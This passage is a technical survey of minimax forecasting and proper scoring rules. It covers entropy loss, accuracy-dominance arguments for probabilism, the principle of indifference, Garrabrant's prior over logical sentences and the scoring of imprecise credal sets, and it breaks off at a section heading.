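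Adding one more constraint can make the highest entropy unattainable. Suppose the average of x³ must also be 1. For the standard normal it is 0, so that distribution is no longer in Γ. Every remaining member has entropy below 1.419, but some come close. Moving one millionth of the normal's probability to near 100 adds 1 to the average of x³ and only 0.01 to the average of x². After small adjustments to the rest, the entropy is about 1.414. Placing less probability further out brings the entropy as close to 1.419 as we like.

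The standard normal is still the minimax forecast, since its expected loss is 1.419 under every member of Γ. This also follows from the theorem if we take the standard normal as the reference μ, which changes every forecast's expected loss by the same constant throughout Γ. In this example, the entropies of the members of Γ approach but never reach that of the limit, which is not in Γ because it violates a constraint.

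The entropy can also drop in the limit. Let the outcomes be the whole numbers from 2 upwards, and let q\*(n) be proportional to 1/(n (ln n)³). This distribution has entropy 1.318. Let Γ contain every distribution under which the forecast q\* has an expected loss of exactly 2. This is a constraint on an average, like those for the price and the die, and q\* itself does not satisfy it. If P is in Γ, then

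H(P) = 2 − KL(P‖q\*),

so every entropy in Γ is below 2.

To come close to 2, we take q\* and move a small share of the probability to a uniform distribution over the numbers from 2 to some very large N, choosing the share so that the expected loss of q\* under the new distribution is 2. For N = 10¹⁰⁰ the share is about 0.0028, and the new distribution's entropy is about 1.97. As N grows, the share tends to zero and the entropy tends to 2. So H\* is 2 and q\* is the minimax forecast, but the entropy of q\* is only 1.318. Adding the limits to Γ would bring q\* into the set, but still no member would have entropy 2.

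The repair that worked for a bounded mean fails for this Γ because it would need a distribution r whose loss grows more slowly than the loss of q\*, which grows roughly like ln n. No such r exists, because probabilities that add up to 1 must fall at least about as fast as 1/n, so the loss must grow at least about as fast as ln n.

Harremoës and Topsøe call this phenomenon entropy loss. They relate it to Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency in a language is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. They also argue that the apparent irregularity of such models brings a desirable kind of stability.

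## What does the result contribute to arguments about rational belief?

So far this report has defined every forecast as a probability distribution. Philosophers who study rational belief want an argument for that requirement, and some also want to know which distribution to hold before seeing any evidence. Several of their arguments treat inaccuracy as a loss, and the proofs use strict propriety and the exchange of minimum and maximum.

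### Why should degrees of belief be probabilities?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's credences are coherent if some probability distribution assigns each proposition the same number that the person does. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain is incoherent, because the two numbers should add up to 1.

Bruno de Finetti gave two arguments against such credences. The first treats them as prices for bets. This person would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't, and would lose 0.30 either way. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane write in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that de Finetti worried people might adjust their prices to what they expect the other bettor to believe. The second argument avoids this by replacing the other bettor with a squared-error penalty.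 For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower total penalty whatever happens.

Log-loss also works, but not in the form we have used. That form depends only on the credence in the outcome that occurred, so someone with credence 1 in every outcome would always lose zero. Pettigrew (2021), in *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, points out that the ordinary log score is therefore not strictly proper once we allow incoherent forecasts. One remedy is to score the credence x in each proposition separately, with a loss of −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false, and to add up these losses.

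| Credences (rain, no rain) | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7 | 1.715 | 1.273 |
| 0.445, 0.555 | 1.619 | 1.178 |

The coherent credences in the second row do better by 0.095 in both cases. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total loss in every possible world. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every world. The theorem covers any finite list of events and any continuous, strictly proper rule for yes-or-no forecasts.

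The claim about coherent forecasts follows from strict propriety. A forecast that comes from a distribution P has a lower expected loss under P than any rival. If a rival's loss were no greater than the forecast's in every world, its expected loss under P could not be higher, so no such rival exists.

For incoherent forecasts, the proof is geometric. A list of 0s and 1s represents each possible world by recording which events happen in it. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists, so they form a convex set. Given an incoherent forecast f, Predd and colleagues find the coherent forecast g that minimizes the extra expected loss from forecasting f instead of g when g is right. The Pythagorean inequality from the loss game also holds here, and it implies that f's loss exceeds g's in every world by at least that amount.

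### The proof from a minimax theorem

Schervish and colleagues reach the same conclusion through what they call a strengthening of the usual minimax theorem. Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, the loss function is bounded below, and an option a₀ has a finite loss in every state but is not a best reply to any distribution over the states. Then some randomized choice of option has a lower expected loss than a₀ in every state. If the set of achievable losses includes its lower boundary, at least one such choice is also a best reply to a distribution over the states.

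To prove this, we subtract a₀'s loss in each state from the loss of every option, so that a₀ scores 0 everywhere. By the minimax theorem, there is a worst-case distribution u for which the min-max equals the lowest expected loss against u. Since a₀ is not a best reply to u, both are below 0. Some randomized choice therefore has a negative expected loss in every state.

Suppose the options are forecasts. Under a strictly proper rule, only coherent forecasts are best replies, so any incoherent forecast with finite losses can serve as a₀. (Schervish and colleagues treat infinite losses separately.) If the rule is continuous, some forecast that beats a₀ is a best reply to u, and strict propriety implies that this forecast is the coherent one given by u. So the best worst-case forecast is again a worst-case distribution, in a game where losses are relative to those of the incoherent forecast.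 In the rain example, u gives rain a probability of 0.445, and the value of the game is −0.095.

Schervish and colleagues also show why continuity matters. Adding ½ to the Brier score for each credence on the wrong side of ½, with exactly ½ counted as low, gives a discontinuous rule that is still strictly proper. Under this rule, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain lose 1.15 if it rains and 0.95 if it doesn't. The coherent forecast of 0.5 for each loses 1 in both cases, and every other coherent forecast loses more than 1.5 in one of them, so no coherent forecast beats the original credences by losing less in both cases. The incoherent credences 0.55 and 0.65 beat them, with losses of 1.125 and 0.925. A coherent forecaster can also beat them by randomizing. Forecasting a 0.5 chance of rain with probability 0.8 and a 0.49 chance with probability 0.2 has expected losses of 1.104 and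 0.896.

If the scoring rules are continuous and proper but not strictly proper, an incoherent forecast may not be dominated. In that case, some coherent forecast has exactly the same losses, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

### Weaker assumptions

Adding up the losses on separate propositions makes sense for money but is less obviously right for accuracy. For example, one might think that having equal credences in two true propositions is a merit in itself, and a sum over separate propositions could miss this. Pettigrew therefore announced a version of the theorem that drops additivity and requires only that the total loss be continuous and strictly proper.

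The theorem is correct, but Nielsen, in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, found mistakes in Pettigrew's proof and gave a new proof. Pettigrew had claimed that divergence is strictly convex and inferred that a closest coherent forecast exists. Strict convexity can fail for log scores, and even when it holds, it does not guarantee a minimum. Divergence can also jump when a forecast contains zeros, just as expected log-loss does. Nielsen shows that divergence is still lower semicontinuous, which is enough for a minimum to exist.

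The rest of Nielsen's argument resembles the mixing proof from the loss game. For an incoherent forecast c, let D(P) be the expected loss of c under P minus the entropy of P, and let P\* be the distribution with the smallest D. Move a small share of P\*'s probability to some world w, and call the result P′. D(P′) is at least D(P\*), and propriety implies that forecasting P′ costs at least H(P\*) under P\*. Together these give

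D(P\*) ≤ (loss of c in w) − (loss of P′ in w).

As the share goes to zero, P′ tends to P\*, so P\* beats c in w by at least D(P\*), which is positive by strict propriety. If c has infinite loss in some worlds, mixing a little of the uniform distribution into P\* gives a forecast that beats c in those worlds too.

Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, proved the theorem by a different, geometric method at about the same time. Pruss (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, then replaced continuity with the weakest condition that guarantees domination however the rule scores incoherent forecasts, provided that the whole rule stays strictly proper. For rules with finite losses, each coherent forecast can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its losses in each world. The condition is that these points leave no gaps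 along the part of their convex hull's boundary that faces lower losses. The discontinuous rule above has gaps on both sides of the forecast 0.5, and the losses of the credences 0.6 and 0.7 lie just behind one of these gaps.

The choice of rule is the most disputed premise. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by absolute error, which is not strictly proper. With three possible outcomes, someone who gives each a credence of ⅓ loses 4/3 whatever happens, while someone who gives each a credence of zero loses only 1, so the incoherent credences dominate the coherent ones. Even changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to 2.01 undoes de Finetti's proof. Critics conclude that requiring a strictly proper rule assumes what the argument should prove, since statisticians designed such rules to favour probabilities. The theorem does prove more than it assumes, because strict propriety alone does not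 guarantee a single rival that loses less in every world. But a person who doubts that rational credences must be probabilities has little reason to accept a rule under which every probability distribution is its own best forecast.

Domination also doesn't make the rival credences reasonable. If good evidence puts the chance of rain at 60%, someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in no rain should lower the second, not adopt 0.445 and 0.555. The theorem covers only finitely many propositions, which Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, calls a significant limitation because arguments from betting don't share it.

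### Should ignorance mean equal probabilities?

Coherence alone permits every probability distribution. The principle of indifference requires a person with no evidence to give every possible world the same probability. We can derive it from minimax reasoning by letting Γ contain every distribution.

With three worlds and ordinary log-loss, the uniform forecast has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.099, in every world. Any other forecast gives some world a probability below ⅓ and has a loss greater than ln 3 if that world is actual. The uniform forecast is therefore the only minimax forecast.

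The proof also works for any other loss function that gives the uniform forecast the same loss in every world and makes it the only best forecast when all worlds are equally likely. Any other forecast then has a higher average loss over the worlds, so its worst-case loss is also higher. Pettigrew used an argument of this kind in 2016 to defend the principle of indifference. His normative premise is that credences are irrational if some alternative has a lower worst-case inaccuracy.

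That premise requires a forecaster to be extremely cautious. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, rejects it because the resulting credences make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose the worlds are the 2,048 possible results of eleven coin tosses, all equally probable. After ten heads in a row, only two of them remain, and they are still equally probable, so the probability of heads on the next toss is still ½. A forecaster who had instead spread the prior evenly over the coin's possible biases would now give heads a probability of 11/12.

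Another objection, from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, is that if evidence supports a definite probability for a proposition, it is hard to see how any other credence could be rational. Pettigrew therefore has to deny that evidence settles such probabilities. Others keep the derivation but read it as practical advice about limiting losses, not as an account of what the evidence supports.

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) now defends a more permissive rule, the generalized Hurwicz criterion. It ranks a choice's possible results from best to worst and gives each rank a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The best choice has the lowest weighted loss. Minimax is the special case in which the worst result has all the weight. *Taking risks and picking priors* works out the solution for three worlds.

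| Weights (best, middle, worst) | Best credences, highest first |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

If we list the worlds from highest credence to lowest, their losses run from lowest to highest, so the weighted loss is an expected loss with the weights as the worlds' probabilities. By strict propriety, it is lowest when the credences equal the weights, provided that the weights don't increase along the list. If the weights do increase, the best credences are the ones closest to the weights that never increase along the list. The answer is the same for every strictly proper rule that scores each world's credence separately and adds up the results.

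The criterion requires uniform credences when the best case has a weight of at most ⅓ and the worst case at least ⅓. These conditions hold for a third of all possible weightings, including equal weights, so the principle of indifference does not depend on the most extreme caution. But every other distribution is optimal for some weights. Pettigrew accepts that the criterion permits credences that block learning, but replies to Myrvold that it no longer requires them.

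The drawback of this reply is that the criterion doesn't determine which world gets which credence. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all six ways of assigning those numbers to the worlds are equally good, so a person with no evidence has to favour one world for no reason.

### Probabilities for sentences that a theory leaves open

We can also use minimax reasoning to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. A theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, neither proves nor refutes some sentences. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms hold, and every sentence is either true or false in each model. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked how to choose a model at random and proposed a worst-case answer.

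Give each sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), with all the weights adding up to 1. Shorter sentences might have larger weights, for example. An assignment q gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1, and it need not be coherent. Its loss in a model M is

Σ μ(φ) · (−ln of the probability that q gives to φ's truth value in M).

Garrabrant's prior is the probability assignment with the lowest worst-case loss over all models. Garrabrant states this as maximizing a score in bits. Giving every sentence probability ½ gives a loss of ln 2 (about 0.693) in every model, so the prior's worst-case loss is at most ln 2.

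We can show that an optimum exists by starting with a sequence of assignments whose worst-case losses approach the greatest lower bound. Some subsequence converges on the first sentence, a further subsequence of that one also converges on the second, and so on. The first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on form a sequence that converges on every sentence. If its limit lost more than the bound in some model, the limit's loss on finitely many sentences would already exceed the bound. Assignments far along the sequence would then also exceed the bound by a fixed amount on those sentences, which contradicts the fact that their worst-case losses approach it.

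The optimal assignment is unique because −ln is strictly convex. If two different assignments were both optimal, they would differ on some sentence, so in every model the loss of their average would be lower than the average of their losses by at least a fixed amount. Garrabrant uses the rescaled geometric mean instead of the ordinary average so that the gain is the same whether that sentence is true or false. We used the same mean to combine two experts' forecasts.

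The optimum must also be coherent. It gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, since otherwise correcting those values would lower the loss in every model. It also makes the probability of φ equal to the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". For example, suppose all three sentences have probability ½ and equal weights. In any model, either all three are false or φ and exactly one of the other two are true. Changing the probabilities to ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓ lowers the total loss on the three sentences, before weighting, from 2.079 to 1.910 in both cases. Garrabrant shows that whenever an assignment breaks this rule, some correction lowers the loss by the same amount in every model, so the assignment cannot be optimal.

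Strict propriety explains why the correction lowers the loss. The new probabilities are consistent with each other, so they define a distribution over the possible cases. Under that distribution, the new assignment has a lower expected loss than the old one. The difference in loss is the same in every case, so the new assignment must have a lower loss in every case.

Garrabrant also proves that an assignment is coherent exactly when no other assignment scores better than it by at least a fixed amount in every model. The largest guaranteed improvement therefore measures how incoherent an assignment is. For finitely many events, *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) similarly measures incoherence by the loss that separates a set of credences from the closest coherent ones.

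### Is the loss the same in every model?

Garrabrant conjectured that the prior has the same loss in every model, which would make it an equalizer. This is true when there are finitely many models and each has a sentence that is true only in that model. The optimum must give every model a positive probability to avoid an infinite loss, and because it is a worst-case distribution, it has the same loss in every model to which it gives positive probability.

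With infinitely many models, the mixing proof gives a slightly weaker result. The entropy of a coherent assignment P is now

H(P) = Σ μ(φ) h(P(φ)),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. H is continuous and the coherent assignments form a compact set, so some P\* has the highest entropy. By the mixing proof, P\* loses at most H(P\*) in every model, so it is Garrabrant's prior. Its average loss over models drawn from P\* is exactly H(P\*). The loss therefore equals H(P\*) in all models except, perhaps, a set to which P\* gives probability zero.

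Such exceptions occur for some weights, so the conjecture is false in general. Suppose a theory's sentences are built from φ₁, φ₂, … with "and", "or" and "not", and its axioms allow at most one φₖ to be true. Let Mₖ be the model in which only φₖ is true, and M∞ the model in which none is. Give each φₖ a weight close to 2^(−k) and all other sentences very small weights. At least one of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ has a probability of ⅓ or less. For that φₖ, the loss on the sentence is greater in Mₖ than in M∞ by at least μ(φₖ) ln 2, which is at least roughly 0.087.

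The other sentences cannot offset this difference if their weights are small enough. The loss in each Mⱼ is at most ln 2, so φⱼ has a probability of at least 2^(−1/μ(φⱼ)). Every sentence true in M∞ is also true in some Mⱼ, so its probability is at least that of φⱼ. This limits the loss in M∞ on each of the other sentences, and small weights keep their total loss as low as we like. M∞ therefore has a lower loss than Mₖ. The prior can neglect M∞ because no sentence is true only in M∞. The example leaves open whether the conjecture holds for more natural weights, such as those based on sentence length.

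Garrabrant also asked whether a computer can approximate the prior, and the entropy formula shows that it can if the weights are computable. The computer lists the theory's theorems and, at each stage, finds the assignment with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints found so far. Any limit of these assignments satisfies every constraint and has an entropy of at least H(P\*), so it must be P\*.

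Garrabrant considered a simpler procedure that starts with probability ½ for every sentence. Whenever a proof shows that exactly one sentence on some list is true, the procedure adjusts the probabilities on that list so that they add up to 1, with the same gain in every model. Garrabrant left open whether this procedure converges, and whether its limit is the prior. The conjecture would follow if the procedure always converged to an assignment with equal losses in every model. Since the conjecture fails for the weights above, the procedure does not always converge to such an assignment for those weights.

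Even if these questions had favourable answers, Garrabrant would not recommend the prior and considers it much worse than Abram Demski's. Demski's prior picks sentences at random and adds each one to a theory if it is consistent with the theory so far. A sentence's probability is the chance that it gets added. The two priors can be close. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and the questions of whether each is true have weights ½, ¼ and ¼. If Demski's prior picks each sentence and its negation equally often, it gives A a probability of 0.375, and its loss is 0.678 if A is true and 0.619 otherwise. Garrabrant's prior gives A a probability of 0.397, and its loss is 0.642 whichever sentence is true. Neither prior gives the three cases equal probabilities, because both depend on the weights, and the worst-case argument gives no way to choose the weights.

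## Can a set of probabilities be scored instead of a single forecast?

The minimax argument replaces a credal set Γ with a single forecast, which hides how much the forecaster did not know. Someone who uses forecasts might therefore prefer to pay the forecaster for reporting Γ itself.

The simplest scheme is to ask for a set of probabilities, find its minimax forecast and score that forecast by log-loss. In the rain example, the minimax forecast for the range from 0.6 to 0.9 is 0.6, so the loss is 0.511 if it rains and 0.916 if it stays dry. But reporting the single value 0.6, or the range from 0.6 to 0.7, gives the same losses. Similarly, every range that includes 0.5 gives the same losses as reporting 0.5. The scheme therefore gives the forecaster no reason to report the whole range.

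Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, looked for a score that uses both endpoints of a probability range. They began with a version of the Brier score that applies squared error to the upper endpoint if it rains and to the lower endpoint if it stays dry. Under this score, a forecaster who reports the range from 0 to 1 always has zero loss, so the score also needs a penalty for wide ranges.

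If the penalty equals the width, the range from 0.6 to 0.9 has a loss of 0.31 if it rains and 0.66 if it stays dry, while the single value 0.6 has losses of only 0.16 and 0.36. If the penalty is 0.3 times the width, the range has losses of 0.10 and 0.45, while the single value 0.68 has losses of 0.102 and 0.462. With this smaller penalty, someone who is sure that the chance of rain is 68% does better by reporting the range.

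### The impossibility result

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no choice of penalty can solve this problem. No real-valued score is strictly proper for ranges if it depends only on the report and the outcome, varies continuously with the report, and is strictly proper for single values. They also assume that a forecaster may always choose a report that loses no more than its rival, whatever the outcome.

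They base the proof on Schervish's formula for proper rules, but the main idea is simple. Suppose a range loses a if it rains and b if it stays dry. As a single-value forecast x rises from 0 to 1, its loss for rain falls continuously, and at x = 1 it is below a by strict propriety. So some x loses exactly a if it rains, unless a is higher than the loss of every single value. If x lost more than b on a dry day, someone sure that the chance was x would prefer to report the range, and the score would not be strictly proper for single values. So x loses at most b, and a forecaster who believes the range has no reason to report it instead of x. (If a is higher than the loss of every single value, forecasting 0 does better in both cases.)

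In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalize the theorem slightly and use it against the philosopher Jim Joyce. Joyce holds both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that we should represent beliefs with sets of probability functions. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that these views are incompatible because no strictly proper measure of accuracy exists for such sets.

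### One endpoint at a time

A score can still reveal either endpoint alone. For the lower one, Seidenfeld and colleagues add 1 to the Brier loss if it stays dry. If the true chance is p, a report of r then has an expected loss of

1 + r² − 2rp.

For any positive r, this is highest at the lowest p in the range, so the lowest p is the best worst-case report. Adding 1 to the loss for rain instead makes the highest p the best worst-case report.

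These constants don't change the best forecast for a known chance of rain, but they tilt the entropy graph and so move the worst-case distribution to one end of the range. Log-loss works similarly. In the rain example, the worst case under ordinary log-loss, and therefore the minimax forecast, is 0.6. Adding 2.2 to the loss for rain moves both to 0.9. But no finite constant works for every range, because Shannon entropy gets arbitrarily steep near 0 and 1.

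Adding the two Brier-based scores fails, as the theorem implies. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.6 and 0.9 has a worst-case expected total of 1.57, while reporting 0.6 for both endpoints lowers it to 1.48. The first score is worst when the chance of rain is 0.6 and the second when it is 0.9, but the worst case for the total has to be at a single chance of rain.

Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore keep the two scores separate and rank one above the other. The forecaster first minimizes the worst case of the higher-ranked score and uses the other only to break ties. This pair of scores is strictly proper for ranges, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because a ranked pair is not a real number. The pair would be hard to turn into a payment, because no amount of money on the second score could compensate for even the smallest difference on the first.

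Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, ask more generally what we can learn about a set by minimizing a worst-case expected loss. A property assigns a value to each set, such as its lower endpoint or its width. They call a property elicitable if, for some loss function, its value is always the minimax choice. Every elicitable property meets four conditions:

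- a set has the same value as its closed convex hull (the smallest closed convex set that contains it);
- if two sets have the same value, so does any weighted average of them;
- if several sets have the same value, so does their union;
- for sets with a single member, ordinary minimization of expected loss gives the value.

Width fails the third condition, because the ranges 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9 each have width 0.1, but the convex hull of their union has width 0.3.

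The pair of endpoints meets all four conditions, but no bounded loss can elicit it. Bailie and Derr point out that, with finitely many outcomes and a bounded loss, a minimax choice for a closed convex set must again be a best reply to every highest-entropy member of the set. For a single distribution with a 60% chance of rain, the optimal pair is (0.6, 0.6), so (0.6, 0.9) can never be a best reply to it.

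There is also a sufficient condition for elicitability. Suppose that, under some loss, each closed convex set of distributions has exactly one highest-entropy member, and that member has exactly one best reply. Then the property that assigns this reply to each set is elicitable. For example, for a yes-or-no event, squared error elicits the mean of the highest-variance distribution in the set. A full characterization of elicitable properties is still an open problem.

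### Other ways to choose a report

A forecaster with a credal set can use decision rules other than minimax. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares the forecasts that three decision rules permit under a strictly proper score for single values.

The first rule, E-admissibility, permits any forecast that is optimal for at least one member of Γ. Because the score is strictly proper, these are exactly the members of Γ. The second, maximality, permits any forecast that no other forecast beats under every member of Γ. These forecasts form the closed convex hull of Γ. The minimax rule permits only one forecast, which is the score's equalizer forecast if that lies in the hull and otherwise the point in the hull nearest to it. For the two bent coins, with 10% and 90% chances of heads, E-admissibility permits only 0.1 and 0.9,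 maximality permits every forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, and minimax permits only 0.5.

The first two results are the same for every strictly proper score, but the third depends on the score. In one example, the equalizer forecast is 0.577 instead of 0.5. Adding up scores for countably many events extends the results to whole distributions.

The difference between a set and its convex hull can matter. Suppose two experts both think that events A and B are independent. The first gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.8. An even mixture of their distributions gives A a probability of 0.5, but 0.56 if B happens, so A and B are no longer independent. E-admissibility preserves the experts' shared judgement, but the method recovers Γ only if the forecaster lists every permitted forecast, and the score gives no incentive to list more than one.

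*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the person who will use the forecast a role in resolving the forecaster's indecision. This decision-maker has a rule for combining the members of a set, such as averaging them or taking the worst case. Singh and colleagues recover the earlier impossibility results when the decision-maker and forecaster do not communicate, but they obtain a strictly proper score for credal sets if the decision-maker draws the rule at random and tells the forecaster only the probabilities of the draw.

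Suppose the decision-maker takes a weighted average of the endpoints of the reported range. If the forecaster knows that the weights will be equal, reporting 0.75 is as good as reporting the range from 0.6 to 0.9. If the weights are random, a report is best for every draw only if both endpoints are right.

This requires the forecaster to evaluate each draw with the weights drawn. Suppose each endpoint has an even chance of getting all the weight. The honest range then has an average log-loss of 0.308 if it rains and 1.609 if it stays dry, while the single value 0.735 has losses of 0.308 and 1.328. A forecaster who compares only these averages will still report a single value.

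### Scoring a set by the decisions it leads to

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that we can't evaluate a reported set without specifying a decision problem and a model of the data. In their scheme, a decision maker with a finite list of actions picks the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the reported set. The score is the loss that action incurs. The data come from a set of distributions Γ, for example one for each region of a country, and the forecaster wants a low expected score under the worst of them.

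The action chosen for Γ has the lowest worst-case loss by definition, so no report has a lower worst-case score than Γ itself. This makes the score proper in a weak sense, but for any one decision problem there are sets for which a single distribution does equally well. Fröhlich and Williamson also prove that, for every report whose closed convex hull differs from that of Γ, Γ does strictly better in some decision problem.

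In the rain example, suppose protection costs 0.75 whatever the weather and being caught unprotected costs 1. Someone who receives the single value 0.6 goes unprotected and has a worst-case expected loss of 0.9. Someone who receives the range from 0.6 to 0.9 buys protection and loses 0.75. The single value 0.9 also leads to buying protection, but it does badly in other problems, such as one where insurance against a dry day costs 0.25 and a dry day without it costs 1. There, the value 0.9 leads to going uninsured, with a worst-case expected loss of 0.4, while the range leads to buying insurance.

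If we know the decision problem in advance, a single forecast is usually enough. Fröhlich and Williamson use Grünwald and Dawid's result to show that the highest-entropy distribution in the set is an optimal forecast if only one action is best under it. If the forecaster sees relevant information first, the entropy to maximize is the average that remains after seeing it. The best single forecast for one problem may be poor for another, as is also true of scoring rules.

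### When a good score and calibration disagree

Fröhlich and Williamson describe calibration in terms of insurance. The forecaster insures the decision-maker's loss, and the premium is the expected loss that the forecast implies. If the forecast is a set of probabilities, the premium is the highest expected loss over its members. The forecast is calibrated if the premium exactly covers the expected loss in the worst case, and sub-calibrated if the premium covers or exceeds it. When the data come from a single distribution, the correct forecast has the best score and is also calibrated, but when they come from a set of distributions, the forecast with the best score may not be calibrated.

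Suppose there are two regions, and the forecaster sees the morning sky but does not know which region it is. In the first, half of the mornings are cloudy, with a 50% chance of rain, and half are stormy, with a 90% chance. In the second, a tenth are cloudy, with a 50% chance of rain, and the rest are stormy, with an 85% chance. Under log-loss, the first region is the worst case, so the best forecasts are 50% for cloudy mornings and 90% for stormy ones. Their worst-case expected loss is 0.509.

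The premium for a stormy morning is the entropy of a 90% chance, which is 0.325. In the second region the expected loss on those mornings is 0.435, so the insurer loses an average of 0.11 on each one. If the forecaster instead reports the range from 85% to 90%, the minimax forecast is 85% and the premium is 0.423, which covers the expected loss in both regions. The worst-case loss over all mornings rises only slightly, from 0.509 to 0.515.

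Reporting the range this way follows the generalized Bayes rule, under which the forecaster conditions every member of Γ on what they have seen and reports all the results. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that this report is calibrated for every decision problem, and that any other closed convex report based on the same information is miscalibrated for some problem.

They tested the theory on American census survey data, using simple models to predict from demographic information whether a person has a job. The groups were the 50 states, with 302,640 examples for California and only 4,552 for Wyoming. One model minimized average log-loss on the pooled data, and others minimized the worst state's loss, measured by log-loss or by one of four asymmetric losses. For the generalized Bayes rule, they fitted a separate model to each state and reported all 50 predictions as a set.

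They then evaluated the forecasts on new data, with a loss of c for wrongly predicting a job and 1 − c for wrongly predicting no job. The table shows the expected loss in the worst state.

| Forecast | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst state, trained for that c | 0.0463 | 0.1050 | 0.1294 | 0.0579 |
| Worst state, log-loss | 0.0476 | 0.1104 | 0.1331 | 0.0632 |
| Pooled data, log-loss | 0.0487 | 0.1120 | 0.1337 | 0.0709 |
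| Set of 50 predictions | 0.0504 | 0.1267 | 0.1440 | 0.0609 |

Training for the right costs gave the lowest loss in every column. The set of predictions had the highest loss in the first three columns, but it was sub-calibrated in almost all cases, while the single forecasts often underestimated their losses. On two smaller problems, predicting heart disease and detecting earrings in photographs, the set sometimes also had the best score. Fröhlich and Williamson present these experiments as illustrations, so the results do not establish how often each outcome occurs.

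Their theory is consistent with the impossibility theorem because they do not claim strict propriety for any single decision problem. They also interpret the set differently, as a description of varying data. If the data come from one unknown distribution, that distribution is the best report under their definition, however little the forecaster knows. They suspect this is why attempts to score a set as an expression of ignorance have failed.

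### Scoring the bets a forecaster would accept

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, keeps real-valued scores and accepts the consequences of the theorem. Here, a credal set corresponds to the gambles with a nonnegative expected payoff under every probability in the set. A forecaster whose credal set puts the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.9 accepts a gamble that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. If the loss is 2 instead, the forecaster rejects both the gamble and its opposite side.

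Once we know the outcome, accepting a gamble that lost counts as a type 1 error, and rejecting one that would have won counts as a type 2 error. The score is a weighted total of both kinds of error over all possible gambles. Konek proves that this score is strictly proper for single distributions if the weight of each error is proportional to the amount lost or missed, with the same constant for both kinds.

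Giving type 1 errors more weight makes some ranges worth reporting. Suppose they count K times as much as type 2 errors, and a gamble wins 1 if it rains and loses k if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is p, accepting it is best when

k ≤ (1/K) · p/(1 − p).

A similar condition applies to gambles that win on dry days. Someone with a range of probabilities would accept the same set of gambles. In odds, the range runs from p/(1 − p) divided by K to p/(1 − p) multiplied by K. With K = 2.45 and p = 0.786, the probabilities run from 0.6 to 0.9.

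With this K, no other report loses less than that range does in both cases. But the range from 0.6 to 0.7 is a poor report under the same score, because a range is undominated only if the odds at its two ends differ by a factor of 6. Each K therefore suits only one degree of imprecision, and anyone who wants to reward a particular range has to choose a score that fits it.

Konek aims to find, for every coherent set of gambles, a score under which no rival dominates that set and every other undominated set is also coherent. For three outcomes, Konek constructs a score that meets the first condition. The second condition depends on two conjectures that Konek leaves unproved.

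Konek agrees with Seidenfeld and colleagues that real-valued scores for sets of probabilities sometimes encourage people to report something other than what they believe, but argues that this can be useful. Such scores may lead an overly cautious forecaster to give a more informative range, and public health officials may want experts to report more cautiously than they normally do. Real-valued scores are also more practical than ranked pairs for training neural networks, because standard training methods need a loss with a gradient.

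Someone still has to decide how much each type of error should count. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, study a related choice for classifiers that may answer with several labels, and they know of no existing practical method for making it. In their procedure, a user chooses between the results of two classifiers, and each answer halves the range of possible trade-offs. For example, one classifier gives a single correct label in 80% of cases, while the other does so in 65% and gives a pair that includes the correct label in another 20%. A user who prefers the second values a correct pair at more than three-quarters of a correct single label.

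## Does the worst-case argument justify adopting the worst-case distribution?

When a price will rise by 0.75 on average, the worst-case distribution gives a fall a probability of 0.038. We have proved that forecasting this distribution achieves the lowest possible worst-case log-loss, but this doesn't settle whether to believe it. Someone who believed it would take the chance of a fall to be 3.8%, although the known average allows any chance from 0 to 12.5%. Under Jaynes's maximum entropy principle, people should adopt this distribution as their belief because it has the highest entropy of those that fit what they know. Grünwald and Dawid suggest that the minimax result might plausibly justify choosing the worst-case distribution, but they neither advocate nor criticize the principle.

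### The case for believing P\*

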